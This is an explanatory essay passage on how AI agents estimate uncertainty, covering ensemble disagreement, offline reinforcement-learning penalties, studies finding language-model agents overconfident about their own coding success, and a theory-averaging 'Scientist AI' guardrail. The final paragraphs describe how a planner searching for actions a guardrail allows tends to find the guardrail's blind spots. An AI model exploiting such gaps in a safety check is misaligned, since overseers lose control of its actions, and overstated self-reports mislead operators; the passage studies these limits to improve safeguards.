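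Comparing each prediction with the observation that followed worked better. The prediction error doubled on the slippery floor. But the robot can measure this error only after it has acted, so it can use the error to decide whether to stop or replan, but not to choose its first push.

Hidden confounders are even harder to detect. Suppose engineers train an ensemble on the hospital's records, using a different sample of patients for each network. With 1,000 patients per network, the networks will agree on the misleading 64% recovery rate to within about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000, to within about 0.3 points. The ensemble's confidence about the records is justified, but even perfect agreement between the networks cannot reveal the confounder.

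An agent can allow for confounding by widening the range of its predictions, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that this can make a model too cautious. A model that allows for any amount of unseen friction might predict that a robot will lose control whenever it accelerates normally.

### Penalties that forbid useful discoveries

A penalty for uncertainty also steers the agent away from unfamiliar options that may be harmless. Ni and colleagues give an example with two slot machines and 100 plays. The recordings cover only one machine, which wins half the time. If the penalty is large enough, the agent will play that machine all 100 times and never try the other.

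Suppose the other machine is equally likely to have a win rate of 20% or 80%. An agent could try it ten times, keep it if it wins at least six times, and otherwise go back.

| Unseen machine | Expected wins with a heavy penalty | Expected wins after trying it |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 20% of the time | 50 | 47 |
| Wins 80% of the time | 50 | 79 |

Trying the machine loses about three wins if it is bad and gains 29 if it is good. The argument depends on being able to go back. If one bad play broke the robot, the penalty would make much more sense.

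Ni and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called NEUBAY. Across 33 standard datasets, it performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods, and it set new records on seven. It did best where the recorded behaviour was poor, because there is more to gain by departing from poor behaviour.

NEUBAY commonly plans 64 to 512 steps ahead, whereas short rollouts are a standard defence against model exploitation. Its long rollouts reduce reliance on the value function, which tends to overrate unfamiliar states. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value estimate at the end of a 200-step rollout has a weight of 13%. To limit the build-up of prediction errors, NEUBAY stops a rollout when the ensemble disagrees too much, so it still relies on disagreement to show where the model is wrong, even though it has dropped the penalty.

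### Measuring the data instead

Kim and colleagues object that an uncertainty penalty relies on the model being uncertain where it is wrong, but generative models can be confident far from their training data. They instead use a certificate that measures support from the training data.

The comparison in the CURE paper suggests that counting data is not enough on its own. All the methods had the same data, with very few recordings of the needed actions. A cautious rule based on counts had a regret of 0.50. A penalty on one model's spread did slightly better, at 0.46, and an ensemble of ten models reached 0.43. CURE, the full procedure, reached 0.39, but it doesn't rely on the certificate alone.

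Counts don't reflect what a model can work out from similar cases. A model that has learned how levers work may be right about a lever nobody has pulled, which is why Yu and colleagues designed MOPO's penalty to follow the estimated error. Counting also requires deciding which situations are alike, since no two camera images are identical. A slippery floor can look exactly like a dry one, so a check based on images would count it as familiar. Good coverage also doesn't rule out a hidden confounder, as with the hospital's records.

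Of these methods, I would trust disagreement most for ranking doubtful actions within familiar conditions, and least for detecting that conditions have changed.

### How well language-model agents predict their own success

An agent built on a language model can state how likely it is to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such estimates on 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, a second agent built on the same model read the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct, without being able to run tests.

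| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates barely separated good code from bad, scoring 0.51 to 0.58, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Estimates made before any work began were slightly better for all three models, though the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began and correctly identified the main risk. After reading the code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

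Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For GPT, this only lowered every estimate by about the same amount, and a simple statistical rescaling of the original answers reduced the error to 0.01. For Claude and Gemini, the estimates fell more on failed attempts than on successful ones, which would be a real improvement if it holds up in a larger test.

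Agreement among the three models was also a poor sign that they were right. Before the work began, they agreed on 87% of tasks about whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those agreements were right. When asked to find bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

Newer models solve more tasks, which would narrow the gap even if their stated confidence stayed the same. But models other than these three are also overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting, and all of them overestimated it, by 13 to 41 percentage points. On harder tasks, their predictions fell, but by less than their success rates did. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's stated confidence can help rank its decisions, but should not be read as a probability without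 recalibration.

Training can improve calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt simulated household tasks and state its chance of success at every step. The training reward included 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

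Most of the gain from training the agent's confidence came from recognising which tasks it would fail. Telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task remained difficult. This difference is easy to miss because late steps in an attempt contain other clues about whether it will succeed. In Hathidara's tests on recorded attempts, a predictor using only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments. An operator could use this kind of confidence to decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is a weaker guide to when to interrupt the agent.

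### Keeping several theories

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose basing an AI's caution on possible explanations of the world instead of on disagreement among a few similar networks. Their *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would generate theories to explain its data, assign each a probability, and average over them to answer questions. It would have no goals of its own and could act as a guardrail for another agent. An earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), studies how such a guardrail could decide which actions to reject by searching for plausible theories that predict harm.

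Suppose a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm. Under one theory, which has a 95% probability of being right, the chance of harm is 0.1%. Under another, which has a 5% probability, it is 40%. A system that kept only the likelier theory would allow the action. Averaging the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each theory, gives about 2.1%, so the guardrail would block it. A stricter rule would use the worst theory that is still plausible, which here gives a 40% chance of harm.

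This could help with the hospital's records where an ensemble can't. If one theory is that doctors give the drug to the sickest patients, the records will never rule it out, so the system will remain unsure about the drug however many patients it has data on. But somebody or something has to propose that theory. Its weight will also depend heavily on how plausible it seemed at the start, because the records can't settle whether it is true.

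There are far too many possible theories to check one by one, so a practical system would need a neural network to find the important ones. That network could miss the same theory every time, as Khan and Šiljak's predictors all missed the slippery floor. A planner searching for actions the guardrail allows would then tend to find the cases where the missing theory mattered.

The designers must also define harm and decide how improbable a theory has to be before the system ignores it. If they keep too many theories, at least one will predict disaster from almost any action, including doing nothing, but if they keep too few, the system will be overconfident again.
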